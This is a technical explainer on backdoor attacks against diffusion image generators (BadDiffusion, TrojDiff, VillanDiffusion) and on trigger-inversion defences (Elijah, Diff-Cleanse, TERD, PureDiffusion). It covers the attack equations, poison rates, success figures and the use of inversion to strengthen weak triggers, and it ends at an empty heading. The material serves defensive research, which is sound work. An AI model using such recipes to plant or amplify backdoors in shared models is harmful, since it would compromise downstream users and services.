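# Removing backdoors from diffusion models by reconstructing the trigger: Elijah, Diff-Cleanse, TERD and PureDiffusion

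## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model?

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image. It starts from a grid of random pixel values and removes a little noise at a time, often over a thousand steps, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that many other tools build on, works this way.

A backdoor is a hidden second behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model. A backdoored diffusion model produces ordinary images from ordinary noise, but when the attacker adds a fixed pattern (the trigger) to the noise, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance (the target). In a common experiment, the trigger is a small grey box and the target is a picture of a hat.

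The main attacks of this kind date from 2022 and 2023, and defences followed quickly. Four of these defences use trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a working trigger from the model alone by optimisation. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) uses the inverted trigger to decide whether a model is backdoored and then to repair it so that the trigger stops working. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also detects and repairs backdoored models, but it repairs them by removing parts of the network. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) detects both backdoored models and single noise inputs that carry a trigger, which a service could then refuse to process, but it does not repair the model. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) only detects backdoors. Its extended version, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*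 (Truong and Le, 2025), does not repair models either, but it adds a use for attackers, who can apply the same inversion to strengthen a trigger that works poorly.

### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model begins by destroying images. Take a real image x_0, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At each of T steps, shrink it very slightly and add a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t x_{t−1} + √(1−α_t) ε

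Here ε is fresh noise, an independent draw from the standard normal distribution for every pixel, and α_t is a number just below 1 that the designer fixes in advance. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so nobody has to run the steps one by one. Write ᾱ_t for the product of α_1 up to α_t, and the noisy image at any step follows directly from the clean one:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

This is the forward equation. As t grows, the image's weight, √ᾱ_t, shrinks and the noise increases. Truong and Le use a schedule with T = 1000, in which the noise variance 1−α_t rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The image's weight is then about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1000, so x_T is practically standard Gaussian noise.

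The network's job is to undo this. During training it receives x_t and the step number t, and it has to estimate the noise ε that went in. Its estimate is written ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the weights, and training minimises the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

over random images, random steps and random noise. This noise-prediction network is usually a U-Net, an architecture that compresses an image and expands it again.

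To generate a picture, draw x_T from pure noise and work backwards from t = T to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t z

Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of fresh noise σ_t z (none at the last step). In the basic model, with no text prompt, the network's only inputs are the current noisy picture and the step number, so anything planted in the starting noise can influence every later step.

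The recipe above is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM. A few relatives of it matter for the attacks and defences:

- DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a faster sampler for the same trained network. It takes perhaps 50 steps where DDPM takes 1000, and it can leave out the fresh noise, in which case the starting noise alone fixes the image.
- NCSN (noise conditional score network) keeps the image at full strength and piles more and more noise on top. Its network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which amounts to predicting the noise up to a scale factor.
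- A latent diffusion model runs the whole process on a compressed code of the image, and a separate decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Stable Diffusion is one of these.
- DPM-Solver, UniPC, DEIS and similar samplers treat denoising as an ordinary differential equation and solve it in a few large, deterministic steps.

### A second forward process

An attacker can backdoor an image classifier simply by stamping a patch on some of the training images and changing their labels to the target class. This method doesn't carry over to a diffusion model, which has no labels and takes pure noise as its input at generation time. The attacker has to design a second forward process that starts from the target and ends in noise centred on the trigger r instead of on zero, and then train the same network to reverse both this process and the normal one.

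Mo and colleagues write the known attacks in one form:

x_t = a(t) x_0 + b(t) ε + c(t) r

In this equation, x_0 is the target. The coefficient c(t) starts at 0, so the process begins at the clean target. It reaches 1 at step T, so the trigger is fully present in the noise from which generation starts. Setting c(t) to 0 throughout gives the ordinary forward equation.

Three attacks use different coefficients. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, and *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) introduced the attack of the same name. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) then generalised BadDiffusion.

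| Attack | a(t), on the target | b(t), on the noise | c(t), on the trigger | Starting noise with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t | mean r, variance 1 |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1−ᾱ_t) | √(1−ᾱ_t), with r = (1−γ)δ | mean r, variance γ² |
| VillanDiffusion | α̂(t) | β̂(t) | ρ̂(t) | mean r, variance β̂²(T) |

BadDiffusion is easiest to understand after subtracting r from both sides, which gives

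x_t − r = √ᾱ_t (x_0 − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε.

This is the ordinary forward equation with the origin moved from zero to r. A single step adds (1−√α_t) r. (Truong and Le give the per-step coefficient as 1−√ᾱ_t, which is the cumulative one, but this error does not affect the formula they use later.) The attacker does not change the sampler, which only subtracts what the network predicts. The trigger can therefore disappear from the image only if the network's noise prediction contains it, and the defences exploit this. For poisoned examples, Chou and colleagues therefore train the network to output ε + λ_t r, where λ_t is called the shift scale.

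During their training, r is a clean image with the trigger pasted over part of it, but at generation time the attacker adds only the trigger pattern to the noise. Most retellings omit this difference, and the defence papers all treat r as one fixed pattern.

TrojDiff leaves the origin unchanged and replaces the noise with a blend of noise and a trigger image δ chosen by the attacker, (1−γ)δ + γε, where the blending factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues blend the two to keep the input roughly within a DDPM's usual input range. At their usual setting, γ = 0.6, the input is 40 percent trigger. For a trigger that covers only a patch, γ becomes a mask with a value of 1 outside the patch, which leaves the noise there unchanged, and 0.1 inside it. Setting it to 0 inside the patch damages the attack, because the model has no randomness in those pixels to turn into varied outputs, and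 a grey square appears in the finished images. Mo and colleagues omit γ from their version of the table and count it as part of the trigger.

The TrojDiff network learns to predict ε alone, with no multiple of the trigger added, so TrojDiff removes the trigger with a modified sampler into which the attacker has written r. An and colleagues point out that someone has to switch to this sampler by hand before the backdoor can work. BadDiffusion is less demanding because adding a pattern to the noise is enough to activate its backdoor.

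The two attacks also add the trigger at different rates. Under the schedule above, c(t) at step 100 is about 0.05 for BadDiffusion and 0.32 for TrojDiff. At step 500 the values are 0.72 and 0.96, and by step 1000 both are essentially 1. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used therefore knows how much of the trigger the noisy image contains only near the end of the forward process.

VillanDiffusion fixes none of the three functions in advance. The attacker chooses the schedules and solves numerically for the amount of trigger to add at each step, which extends the attack to models such as NCSN, where a(t) is always 1. Chou, Chen and Ho generalised the attack because BadDiffusion fails with the fast deterministic samplers that most people use. They show that this happens because the multiple of r that the network should learn depends on how random the sampler is. A fully deterministic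 sampler needs twice the multiple that a fully random one does, and BadDiffusion trained for the random case. VillanDiffusion builds the correction into the training loss and includes BadDiffusion as a special case. It also backdoors a text-to-image model with trigger words in the caption.

### What the attacks achieved

Researchers usually measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of images generated with the trigger that match the target. When the target is one particular image, they compute the mean squared error (MSE) between each output and the target and count the outputs that fall below a threshold, as Chou and colleagues do in VillanDiffusion. If the target is a whole class of images, they use a classifier to identify matches. Because the criteria vary, ASR figures from different papers are only loosely comparable. BadDiffusion reports the average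 MSE over 10,000 triggered samples instead of ASR.

An attacker also needs the poison rate, the share of training examples that teach the backdoor, to be low. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public DDPM for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, using two triggers (a grey box and a stop sign) and five target images. A poison rate of 5 percent was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, and in some cases ten passes through the data were enough. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 256×256 faces, they used a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, and 20 percent was enough. Normal image quality did not suffer, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. At poison rates under 30 percent, the CIFAR-10 models scored slightly better than the clean one. Fine-tuning on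 the original data probably helped.

VillanDiffusion needed a poison rate of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, across seven samplers in nine configurations, and 20 percent on CelebA-HQ. The CelebA-HQ faces got worse, with FID rising by 25 to 85 percent, which Chou and colleagues attribute to too little training. They also report the first successful attacks on latent diffusion models and on score-based models like NCSN.

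TrojDiff widened the range of targets. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, when triggered through the noise, always aim at a single image. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target:

- A single image, Mickey Mouse in their experiments.
- A class that the model already knows how to draw. For CIFAR-10 they chose horses, and for the face dataset CelebA they chose smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths.
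- A class from outside the training data, the handwritten digit 8.

Average ASR for the outside class was between 98 and 100 percent on both datasets, with both DDPM and DDIM sampling. The paper says every outside-class result was above 98 percent, but it also reports one of 97.6. ASR was lower for the inside class, at 84.7 percent for horses with DDPM, but the classifier used to measure it recognises only 90 percent of real horse photographs. On CelebA, 94.7 percent of triggered images were classified as the target class, compared with 89.6 percent of real photographs of that class. When the target was a single image of Mickey Mouse, the outputs were nearly identical to it, with an average MSE on the order of 0.0001 or less.

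The inside-class attack has no separate poison rate. Every horse image in a training batch is used both as a normal example and as the endpoint of the backdoor process, so the share of horses in the data determines the amount of poisoning. Training time mattered more. In one DDIM experiment with horses as the target, ASR was zero after 20,000 steps and 85.9 percent after 50,000, and it levelled off at around 100,000 steps.

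The kind of target affects how easily a defender can notice a backdoor. A model that draws the same hat a hundred times in a row is plainly doing something odd. But if a CIFAR-10 model draws a hundred different horses, no single image reveals the backdoor, because a clean model also draws a horse about one time in ten.

### Who attacks whom

In the attack papers, the user downloads a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or pays somebody else to train one. The attacker trains the model and so controls the data, the loss function and the settings. A careful user will test the model before relying on it, typically by generating images without the trigger and computing FID. The attacker designs the backdoored model to pass this test, and the CIFAR-10 results above suggest that it often will.

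An and colleagues give the example of a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells access to it. An attacker who can make the service produce an illegal image can ruin the company or get it prosecuted. In their other, subtler example, a company trains a facial-expression classifier on synthetic faces from a backdoored generator, and the attacker uses the trigger to bias the synthetic data. In both cases, the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input. That is plausible when users supply a starting image, such as when they ask a model to fill in the damaged part of a photograph, and Chou and colleagues showed that BadDiffusion works there too. It is much less plausible when a service draws its own random noise and shows users only the result. The papers spend little time on this difference, although it affects how much the threat matters in practice.

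The defender has the downloaded model and full access to its weights. The coefficients a(t) and b(t) in the table mostly follow from the model's normal noise schedule, so the defender can work them out, except for TrojDiff's γ. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target, c(t), or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse can invert a trigger and detect a backdoor without any images. Their repair stages need clean images, but the suspect model can generate these from ordinary noise.

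Simple defenses have limited success. Chou and colleagues found by accident that clipping the estimated image to the range −1 to 1 at every denoising step disabled BadDiffusion with almost no loss of image quality. But their VillanDiffusion experiments, published about six months later, showed that with deterministic samplers, clipping usually failed to disable the backdoor and made normal images worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not remove the backdoor either, according to An and colleagues.

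### Why the classifier defence does not carry over

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for image classifiers by Bolun Wang and colleagues, is the natural method to borrow. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes and has a backdoor that targets one of them. For each class, Neural Cleanse uses gradient descent to search for the smallest patch that, pasted onto any picture, makes the classifier assign it to that class. The patch has to be fairly large for the nine untargeted classes because it must outweigh the picture's real content, whereas the backdoor makes a tiny patch enough for the target class. One patch far smaller than the others therefore reveals the backdoor, its target class and the rough shape of the trigger.

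Almost none of this works on a diffusion model. The search needs a target output, such as class 7, and a diffusion model has no classes. The defender cannot search for a trigger that produces the target image instead, because the defender does not know that image. There are also far too many possible images to try them all. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible answers, whereas a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels. Truong and Le therefore call search-based defences nearly infeasible for diffusion models.

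A diffusion model has no list of answers, so the defender also has only one search result and nothing to compare it with. Neural Cleanse can tell whether a patch is suspiciously small by comparing it with the other nine, so it needs no absolute threshold. Size would be a poor clue in a diffusion model anyway, since TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger covers the whole input.

An and colleagues add that the usual way of confirming a recovered trigger doesn't work either. With a classifier, the defender pastes the recovered patch onto clean images and counts how many labels flip, which gives the ASR. With a diffusion model, the defender can't compute the ASR without knowing the target. Even when the goal is clear, gradients are harder to compute, because a classifier produces its output in one pass while a DDPM takes a thousand. Truong and Le name this chain of passes as the main obstacle for gradient-based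 methods.

The defender can, however, use the side effects of the attack. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion leave a multiple of the trigger in the network's noise predictions, which are available after one pass. All three attacks also make the outputs less varied when the trigger is present, drastically if the target is a single image and only mildly if it is a class. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion start from the noise predictions, while Diff-Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the finished images resemble one another.

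## How can a trigger be recovered from the model's noise predictions?

A BadDiffusion network's noise predictions contain a multiple of the trigger. A defender who knows that multiple can search for the trigger by adding candidate patterns to random noise and checking whether the network's prediction contains the same pattern scaled by that multiple. Elijah and PureDiffusion both work this way, but they differ in how they obtain the multiple and in how many denoising steps they use.

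### How much of the trigger the network predicts

BadDiffusion's reverse step follows from the same shift of origin as its forward process. Write the ordinary denoising step for x − r instead of x, then add r back to both sides:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1−√α_t) r − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε ] + σ_t z

A triggered input that follows this equation ends at the target. But the user's sampler has no term for r, and it uses the network's prediction ε_θ(x_t, t) in place of ε. The two steps agree only if that prediction makes up the difference, which means

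ε_θ(x_t, t) = ε + λ_t r, with λ_t = (1−√α_t) √(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t).

Chou and colleagues put this fraction into BadDiffusion's training loss. It simplifies, because 1−α_t equals (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t):

λ_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) / (1+√α_t)

The noise ε averages to zero, so the mean prediction over many triggered inputs is λ_t r. The trigger is hard to see in any single prediction because the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of 1, while half a trigger adds at most 0.5. Averaging 100 predictions reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, which makes the trigger pattern visible.

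The first denoising step shows where the half comes from. With the standard 1000-step schedule, α_T is 0.98. The sampler subtracts about 2 percent of whatever the network predicts, and it needs to subtract about 1 percent of the trigger. The network therefore has to predict about half of the trigger. The same schedule gives these values at other steps:

| Step t | Trigger's weight in the noisy image, 1−√ᾱ_t | Shift scale λ_t |
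|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.994 | 0.5025 |
| 990 | 0.993 | 0.5025 |
| 950 | 0.990 | 0.5024 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Denoising proceeds from the top row of the table to the bottom. λ_t barely changes over the first half of the process and falls towards zero near the end. It depends only on the noise schedule, so a grey box trigger and a stop sign trigger have the same λ_t. For any schedule made of many small steps, λ_t starts near 0.5 because √α_t is close to 1. λ_T would approach 1 only if the last forward step wiped out almost the whole image.

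The papers disagree about the sign of the shift. An and colleagues list BadDiffusion's shift in their appendix with α_t − 1 in the denominator, which makes it negative, but their own search uses a positive multiple of r. Mo and colleagues write the general training loss as if the network predicted ε minus a multiple of r. The sampler subtracts the prediction, so the multiple has to be positive to remove the trigger. This report therefore takes λ_t to be positive.

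### Elijah's single step

Elijah uses only the first denoising step, t = T. This is a convenient place to look because the defender can build a triggered input there without knowing the target, whose weight in the image is negligible at this step. The input is simply noise plus trigger. An and colleagues search for the pattern τ that minimises

L(τ) = ‖ E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖

where M is the noise-prediction network, E is the average over random noise ε, and λ is set to 0.5. If the network doesn't predict noise, they also subtract its prediction for the clean input, M(ε, T), inside the average.

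An and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 by grid search rather than deriving it. They tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of their models and kept the one that gave the best backdoor detection, which was the grid point closest to 0.5025. Their argument starts with a network that outputs the next, slightly cleaner image, and λ is the trigger's weight in that image. For BadDiffusion this weight would be about 0.99. They then point out that most diffusion networks predict noise instead, but they keep the symbol λ even though it now stands for a different quantity.

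The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a starting τ, with every pixel value uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a batch of random noise, add τ to each sample, and run the network once at step T.
3. Average the predictions, compute the loss, and adjust τ by gradient descent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return τ.

An and colleagues use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1. They make 100 updates for DDPM and NCSN models and 10 for latent diffusion models and for models attacked through deterministic samplers. GPU memory limits the batch to 100 noise samples for 32×32 images, 50 for 128×128 and 20 for 256×256. The average is therefore noisiest for the largest images, where the leftover noise per pixel value is 0.22, compared with 0.1 for the smallest.

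The search takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, it uses 100 updates with 100 samples each, for a total of 10,000 forward evaluations, as many as a 1000-step sampler needs to generate ten images. Each update also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, but only one pass through the network.

A weakness of the loss is that τ = 0 also minimises it, so a search can end there without finding a trigger, even in a backdoored model. If the defender adds nothing to the noise, the network predicts the noise itself, and the average prediction is zero, which equals half of τ.

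An idealised network shows when this happens. At step T a clean input is practically pure noise, so the best prediction is the input itself. For a triggered BadDiffusion input, the best prediction is the input minus half of the trigger: subtracting r recovers the noise, and adding r/2 gives the output that the attacker trained for. Suppose the network treats every input as whichever of the two is more likely. Elijah's loss then becomes

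L(τ) = ½ · min( ‖τ‖, ‖τ − r‖ )

which is half the distance from τ to zero or to the real trigger, whichever is nearer. (This ignores a tiny correction for the poison rate.) If the search starts nearer to the trigger, it slides to the trigger. If it starts nearer to zero, it slides to zero.

Elijah starts its search from pixel values that average 0.5. In the idealised case, this starting point is closer to the trigger than to zero if the trigger is a uniform patch with values between 0 and 1. If the trigger is a dark patch with negative values, the starting point is closer to zero and the search fails.

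In real networks, An and colleagues observe that the inverted trigger usually differs from the real one and still activates the backdoor, so the loss must have more than two low points. The starting values should matter most for the models that get only 10 updates. Adam moves each pixel value by roughly the learning rate per update, so ten updates can move it by about 1, which is no more than the width of the range the starting values were drawn from. TERD adds a term to its loss that rewards larger patterns, to counter the zero solution, but Elijah has no such term.

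### Is 0.5 the right number?

Truong and Le objected in 2024 that Elijah used the constant without justification. Mo and colleagues called it a trade-off between BadDiffusion, for which they put the multiple at 1 as t approaches T, and TrojDiff, for which it is 0. They warned that a wrong multiple could make the defence fail in difficult cases.

They are mistaken about BadDiffusion. Their formula, √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t), is the one derived above. With the standard schedule, its numerator approaches 1 and its denominator approaches 1.99, so the result is 0.5025. Truong and Le adopted this view in 2025, when they wrote that their measured scales explain why Elijah's 0.5 works.

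Mo and colleagues are right about TrojDiff. Chen and colleagues' modified sampler removes the trigger, so the mean prediction doesn't contain it. When τ is exactly the real trigger, Elijah's loss is therefore half the trigger's length instead of zero. Elijah also adds its candidate to full-strength noise, while TrojDiff shrinks the noise by the blending factor γ, so even with the exact trigger, Elijah would feed the network an input unlike those in its backdoor training.

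This dispute left out VillanDiffusion, for which Chou and colleagues double the multiple when they build the backdoor for deterministic samplers. If the attacker keeps BadDiffusion's trigger schedule on a DDPM, the numbers at step T are as follows:

| Attack | Multiple of r in the mean prediction | Elijah's loss at the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.5025 | 0.0025 ‖r‖ |
| VillanDiffusion, stochastic sampler | 0.5025 | 0.0025 ‖r‖ |
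| VillanDiffusion, deterministic sampler | 1.005 | 0.505 ‖r‖ |
| TrojDiff | 0 | 0.5 ‖r‖ |

The value 0.5 is in the middle of the range, though not for the reason Mo and colleagues give. It is almost exactly right for the attack that Elijah's loss fits best, too high for one other attack and too low for another, by about the same amount.

Changing λ to 1 would not make the search work in the deterministic case. A multiple of 1 means that the network, given noise plus trigger, predicts noise plus trigger, so it copies its input just as it does with clean noise. In the ideal case, the first step therefore contains almost no information about the trigger, and nearly every pattern would satisfy the loss. An and colleagues nonetheless report detecting these backdoors reliably, while other groups that later reran Elijah got much worse results on VillanDiffusion. The idealised calculation can't show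 which results are right, but it is a reason to look beyond the first step.

### PureDiffusion's first version: ten steps

The 2024 version of PureDiffusion extends the search to later steps, so it needs a value of the scale λ_t for each one. Truong and Le first prove that these values are the same for every trigger. Their proof is essentially the derivation above. They equate the backdoored reverse step with the sampler's step, and the resulting λ_t doesn't depend on the trigger's shape or size. They leave out ε, so their result holds only for the average prediction. They work this out for BadDiffusion and suggest that similar analyses will work for the other attacks.

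If the scales don't depend on the trigger, a defender can measure them with a trigger of their own. Truong and Le do this as follows:

1. Choose an arbitrary surrogate trigger s.
2. Copy the suspect model and plant a BadDiffusion backdoor with trigger s in the copy. If the suspect model already had a backdoor, the copy now has two.
3. Add s to random noise, run the copy's denoising process, and record the noise prediction at every step.
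4. At each step, find the multiple of s that comes closest to the prediction.

The last step is an ordinary least-squares fit. Setting the derivative of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t s‖² to zero gives

λ_t = ( ε_θ(x_t, t) · s ) / ‖s‖²

where the dot is the sum of the products of matching pixel values. The noise in the prediction causes an error of about 1/‖s‖ in each estimate. For a 14×14 patch with all three colour values at 1, ‖s‖ is about 24, so a single prediction already determines λ_t to within about 0.04, and averaging over a batch improves on that. When Truong and Le repeated the measurement with several pairs of trigger and target, they got almost the same curve each time.

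The measurement confirms the theory, but a defender facing BadDiffusion can skip the measurement because the formula in the proof gives the scales without any training. Planting a surrogate requires carrying out a whole backdoor attack first. The scales are the same for all triggers but differ between attacks, so a surrogate planted with BadDiffusion's recipe gives the wrong scales if the real attacker used TrojDiff.

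With the scales in hand, PureDiffusion minimises

L(τ) = E ‖ ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε), t) − λ_t τ ‖²

Here x_t(τ, ε) is the image that the suspect model produces when it starts from ε + τ and denoises down to step t. For each update, the algorithm picks a random t, runs the model from T to t, compares the last prediction with λ_t τ, and backpropagates through every network evaluation in that run. Long chains use a lot of memory, so Truong and Le stop after the first ten of the 1000 steps. They use Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 40. They find thirty updates enough for most triggers but allow more for those that are hard to invert. A real defender, who doesn't know the trigger, would have to fix the number of updates in advance or find some other sign that the search has finished.

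Over the ten steps that PureDiffusion uses, the scale λ_t stays at 0.5025 to four decimal places, so Elijah's constant 0.5 would have worked just as well. Truong and Le present the scales as the central advance over Elijah, but any gain that PureDiffusion makes over Elijah against BadDiffusion must come from another part of the method.

The most likely source is the chain of denoising steps itself. When a backdoored model is given the right trigger, the trigger survives the first ten steps almost intact, because what the network subtracts cancels the sampler's rescaling of the image. The trigger's weight falls only from 0.994 to 0.993. For any other pattern, the network ideally just copies its input at this stage, and the pattern then fades with each step, to about 90 percent after ten. A candidate trigger therefore has to produce the right response several times in a row, on images that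 already contain the results of earlier responses. A pattern that fits the first step by accident may fail at later ones.

PureDiffusion's loss also differs from Elijah's in the order of its steps. Elijah averages the predictions and then measures how far the average is from λτ. PureDiffusion's loss, as written in the paper, measures each prediction's squared distance from λτ and then averages those values. The result equals the square of Elijah's distance plus the variance of the predictions. On CIFAR-10 that variance is about 3,072, one for each pixel value, so the loss stays large even at the real trigger. The search can also lower the loss by finding patterns that make the predictions less varied, even if those patterns are no closer to the trigger.

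The zero solution remains when more steps are added, because with τ = 0 the chain is ordinary denoising and the average noise prediction is zero at every step.

### PureDiffusion's second version: two losses

In the 2025 version, Truong and Le distinguish two kinds of defender. A white-box defender has the weights and the noise schedule and computes λ_t from a formula. A grey-box defender can observe only the starting noise, the intermediate images and the output. They propose the surrogate measurement described above for the grey-box defender.

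The grey-box setting is hard to reconcile with the method. Planting a BadDiffusion surrogate requires training a copy of the model with a forward process built from the noise schedule, and the search for τ then requires gradients through the network. Truong and Le assume that users can fine-tune the model on their own data, but ordinary fine-tuning would provide neither that form of training nor the gradients.

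For the white-box defender, they give one formula per attack:

- For BadDiffusion, the formula is the one derived above.
- For TrojDiff, they obtain λ_t = k_t (1−γ) √(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t), as a multiple of the attacker's trigger image δ. The number k_t controls how much of the trigger the attacker adds at step t.
- For VillanDiffusion, they obtain λ_t = h_t √α_t √(1−ᾱ_t) / (v_t (1−α_t)). Here h_t is the amount of trigger that the attacker adds at step t, and v_t is the share of the previous image that remains.

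The TrojDiff formula conflicts with the attack's training target, which contains no trigger. At step T, the formula equals about half of the pattern that the attacker adds to the noise. Truong and Le assume that the network's prediction must later remove any trigger the forward process adds, which is true only when the user runs an ordinary sampler.

The VillanDiffusion formula has no term for the sampler's randomness, so it gives the value for stochastic samplers, which is half the correct value for a backdoor built for deterministic samplers. With BadDiffusion's trigger schedule, it reduces to BadDiffusion's formula.

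A defender also has to know which attack was used to choose the right formula, but Truong and Le's threat model assumes the defender doesn't know this. In practice the choice matters less than it seems, because at the start of denoising on a standard DDPM, all three formulas give about half of the added trigger (for VillanDiffusion, again with BadDiffusion's schedule). PureDiffusion's scales are therefore close to Elijah's 0.5 at that point, even for the attack where 0.5 is wrong.

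The first of the two losses, the multi-timestep distribution-shift loss (L_MDS), extends the 2024 loss from ten steps to fifty. At the fiftieth step, λ_t for BadDiffusion is still 0.5024, so the longer chain again leaves the scale practically unchanged, though it does change how consistently the trigger must work.

The second, the denoising-consistency loss or L_DC, is new in this version and needs no scale. The idea is that two different noise samples with the same trigger should lead to the same target, so the model should treat them alike once the difference in noise is out of the way:

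L_DC(τ) = E ‖ [ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε₁), t) − n(ε₁)] − [ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε₂), t) − n(ε₂)] ‖²

The term n(ε) is the part of the prediction that comes from the noise, and its form depends on the type of diffusion model. At step T of a DDPM, it is ε. For a BadDiffusion model with the right trigger, the first bracket is then ε₁ + λ_T r − ε₁ = λ_T r, and the second bracket is also λ_T r. Their difference is zero for any λ_T, so using the wrong scale does not affect the loss. This makes the loss a better fit for TrojDiff and for VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers.

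Because of this cancellation, L_DC can hardly distinguish a trigger from an arbitrary pattern at the first step alone. If a network simply copies its input at step T, each bracket leaves τ, and the difference is again zero for any pattern. L_DC therefore depends on later steps or on a good starting point. It also assumes a single target image. If the target is a class, such as horses, two runs with the same trigger can produce different horses, and their predictions need not agree.

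Truong and Le use the losses in sequence instead of adding them together. They start from Gaussian noise and make 30 updates with L_MDS, using a batch of 8 and a learning rate of 0.1, then 500 updates with L_DC, using a batch of 16 and a learning rate of 0.5. L_MDS alone produced triggers that worked more often (an attack success rate of 93 percent, against 73 percent for L_DC alone), while L_DC alone produced triggers closer to the real one (a distance of 19, against 30 for L_MDS alone). On both measures, using the losses in sequence matched or slightly beat the better of the two.

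Refinement takes most of the computation. With an average chain of 25 steps, the total comes to roughly 200,000 forward evaluations, about twenty times as many as Elijah needs on CIFAR-10. Truong and Le still report a running time of only about 40 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so the search is practical for anyone who can run the model. Nearly all of the evaluations go to L_DC, the loss that doesn't use the shift scales. TERD, published a year earlier, bases its entire search on a very similar comparison between two noise samples.

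## How can a trigger be recovered without knowing how the attacker scaled it?

Elijah and the first loss in PureDiffusion both need a value for the shift scale, and the right value depends on the attack. TERD and Diff-Cleanse don't need one. TERD compares two of the network's noise predictions in a way that cancels the scale. Diff-Cleanse uses the finished images instead, searching for a pattern that makes them resemble one another.

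### Cancelling the scale

For a noisy image that contains the trigger r and the noise ε, the attacker trains the network to output ε + λ_t r. The network's error on one such image is

e(ε) = ε_θ(x_t(ε, r), t) − ε − λ_t r

and the attacker's loss is the average length of this error. Mo and colleagues write the scale as d(t), with the opposite sign. A defender who doesn't know λ_t can't compute the error, even for a candidate trigger that happens to be exactly right.

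Now take two independent noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, with the same step, the same underlying image and the same trigger. The term λ_t r is identical in both errors, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

e(ε₁) − e(ε₂) = [ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂]

The right-hand side contains only the network's outputs and noise that the defender drew. The triangle inequality connects it to the attacker's loss. The difference between two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together, so

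½‖e(ε₁)‖ + ½‖e(ε₂)‖ ≥ ½‖e(ε₁) − e(ε₂)‖.

The left side, averaged over the noise, is the attacker's loss, so the right side is a lower bound on that loss. If the attacker trained the network well, the loss is close to zero at the real trigger, so the bound must be close to zero there too.

With an ideal network at step T, the multiple of r that remains in each square bracket depends on the attack. It is the same in both brackets, so the difference between them is zero for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

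### What a small lower bound leaves open

Mo and colleagues argue that a defender can minimise the bound instead of the attacker's loss, because the bound reaches its minimum when that loss is zero. A small bound is necessary for a small loss but not sufficient, because two large errors also cancel if they are equal.

An ideal clean network copies its input at step T, so given noise plus any pattern τ, it predicts noise plus τ. The target in BadDiffusion's loss includes only half of τ, so the error is τ/2 regardless of the noise. The attacker's loss is then ‖τ‖/2, which can be arbitrarily large, while the lower bound is exactly zero.

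The all-zero pattern passes as well, as it does in Elijah's search. To counter it, Mo and colleagues subtract a multiple of the pattern's size, which gives TERD's loss:

L(τ) = ‖ [ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂] ‖ − w‖τ‖

A larger τ now lowers the loss, as long as the two brackets still match. The paper's text describes the size term as an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel values), but its formulas show an L2 norm (the pattern's Euclidean length).

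The size term is weak under either reading. Its weight w is 0.00005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 on larger images, and the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate that starts at 0.5. With plain SGD and the L1 norm, the term moves each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 0.000025 per update, or 0.075 over the 3,000 updates of the first stage. With the L2 norm, it can lengthen the whole pattern by at most 0.075, whereas a white 14×14 patch has a length of about 24. The term can push the search away from zero where the rest of the loss is flat, but it can't build a trigger. The search starts from a random pattern, and nearly all of the trigger's shape has to come from comparing the two predictions.

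### Estimation near pure noise

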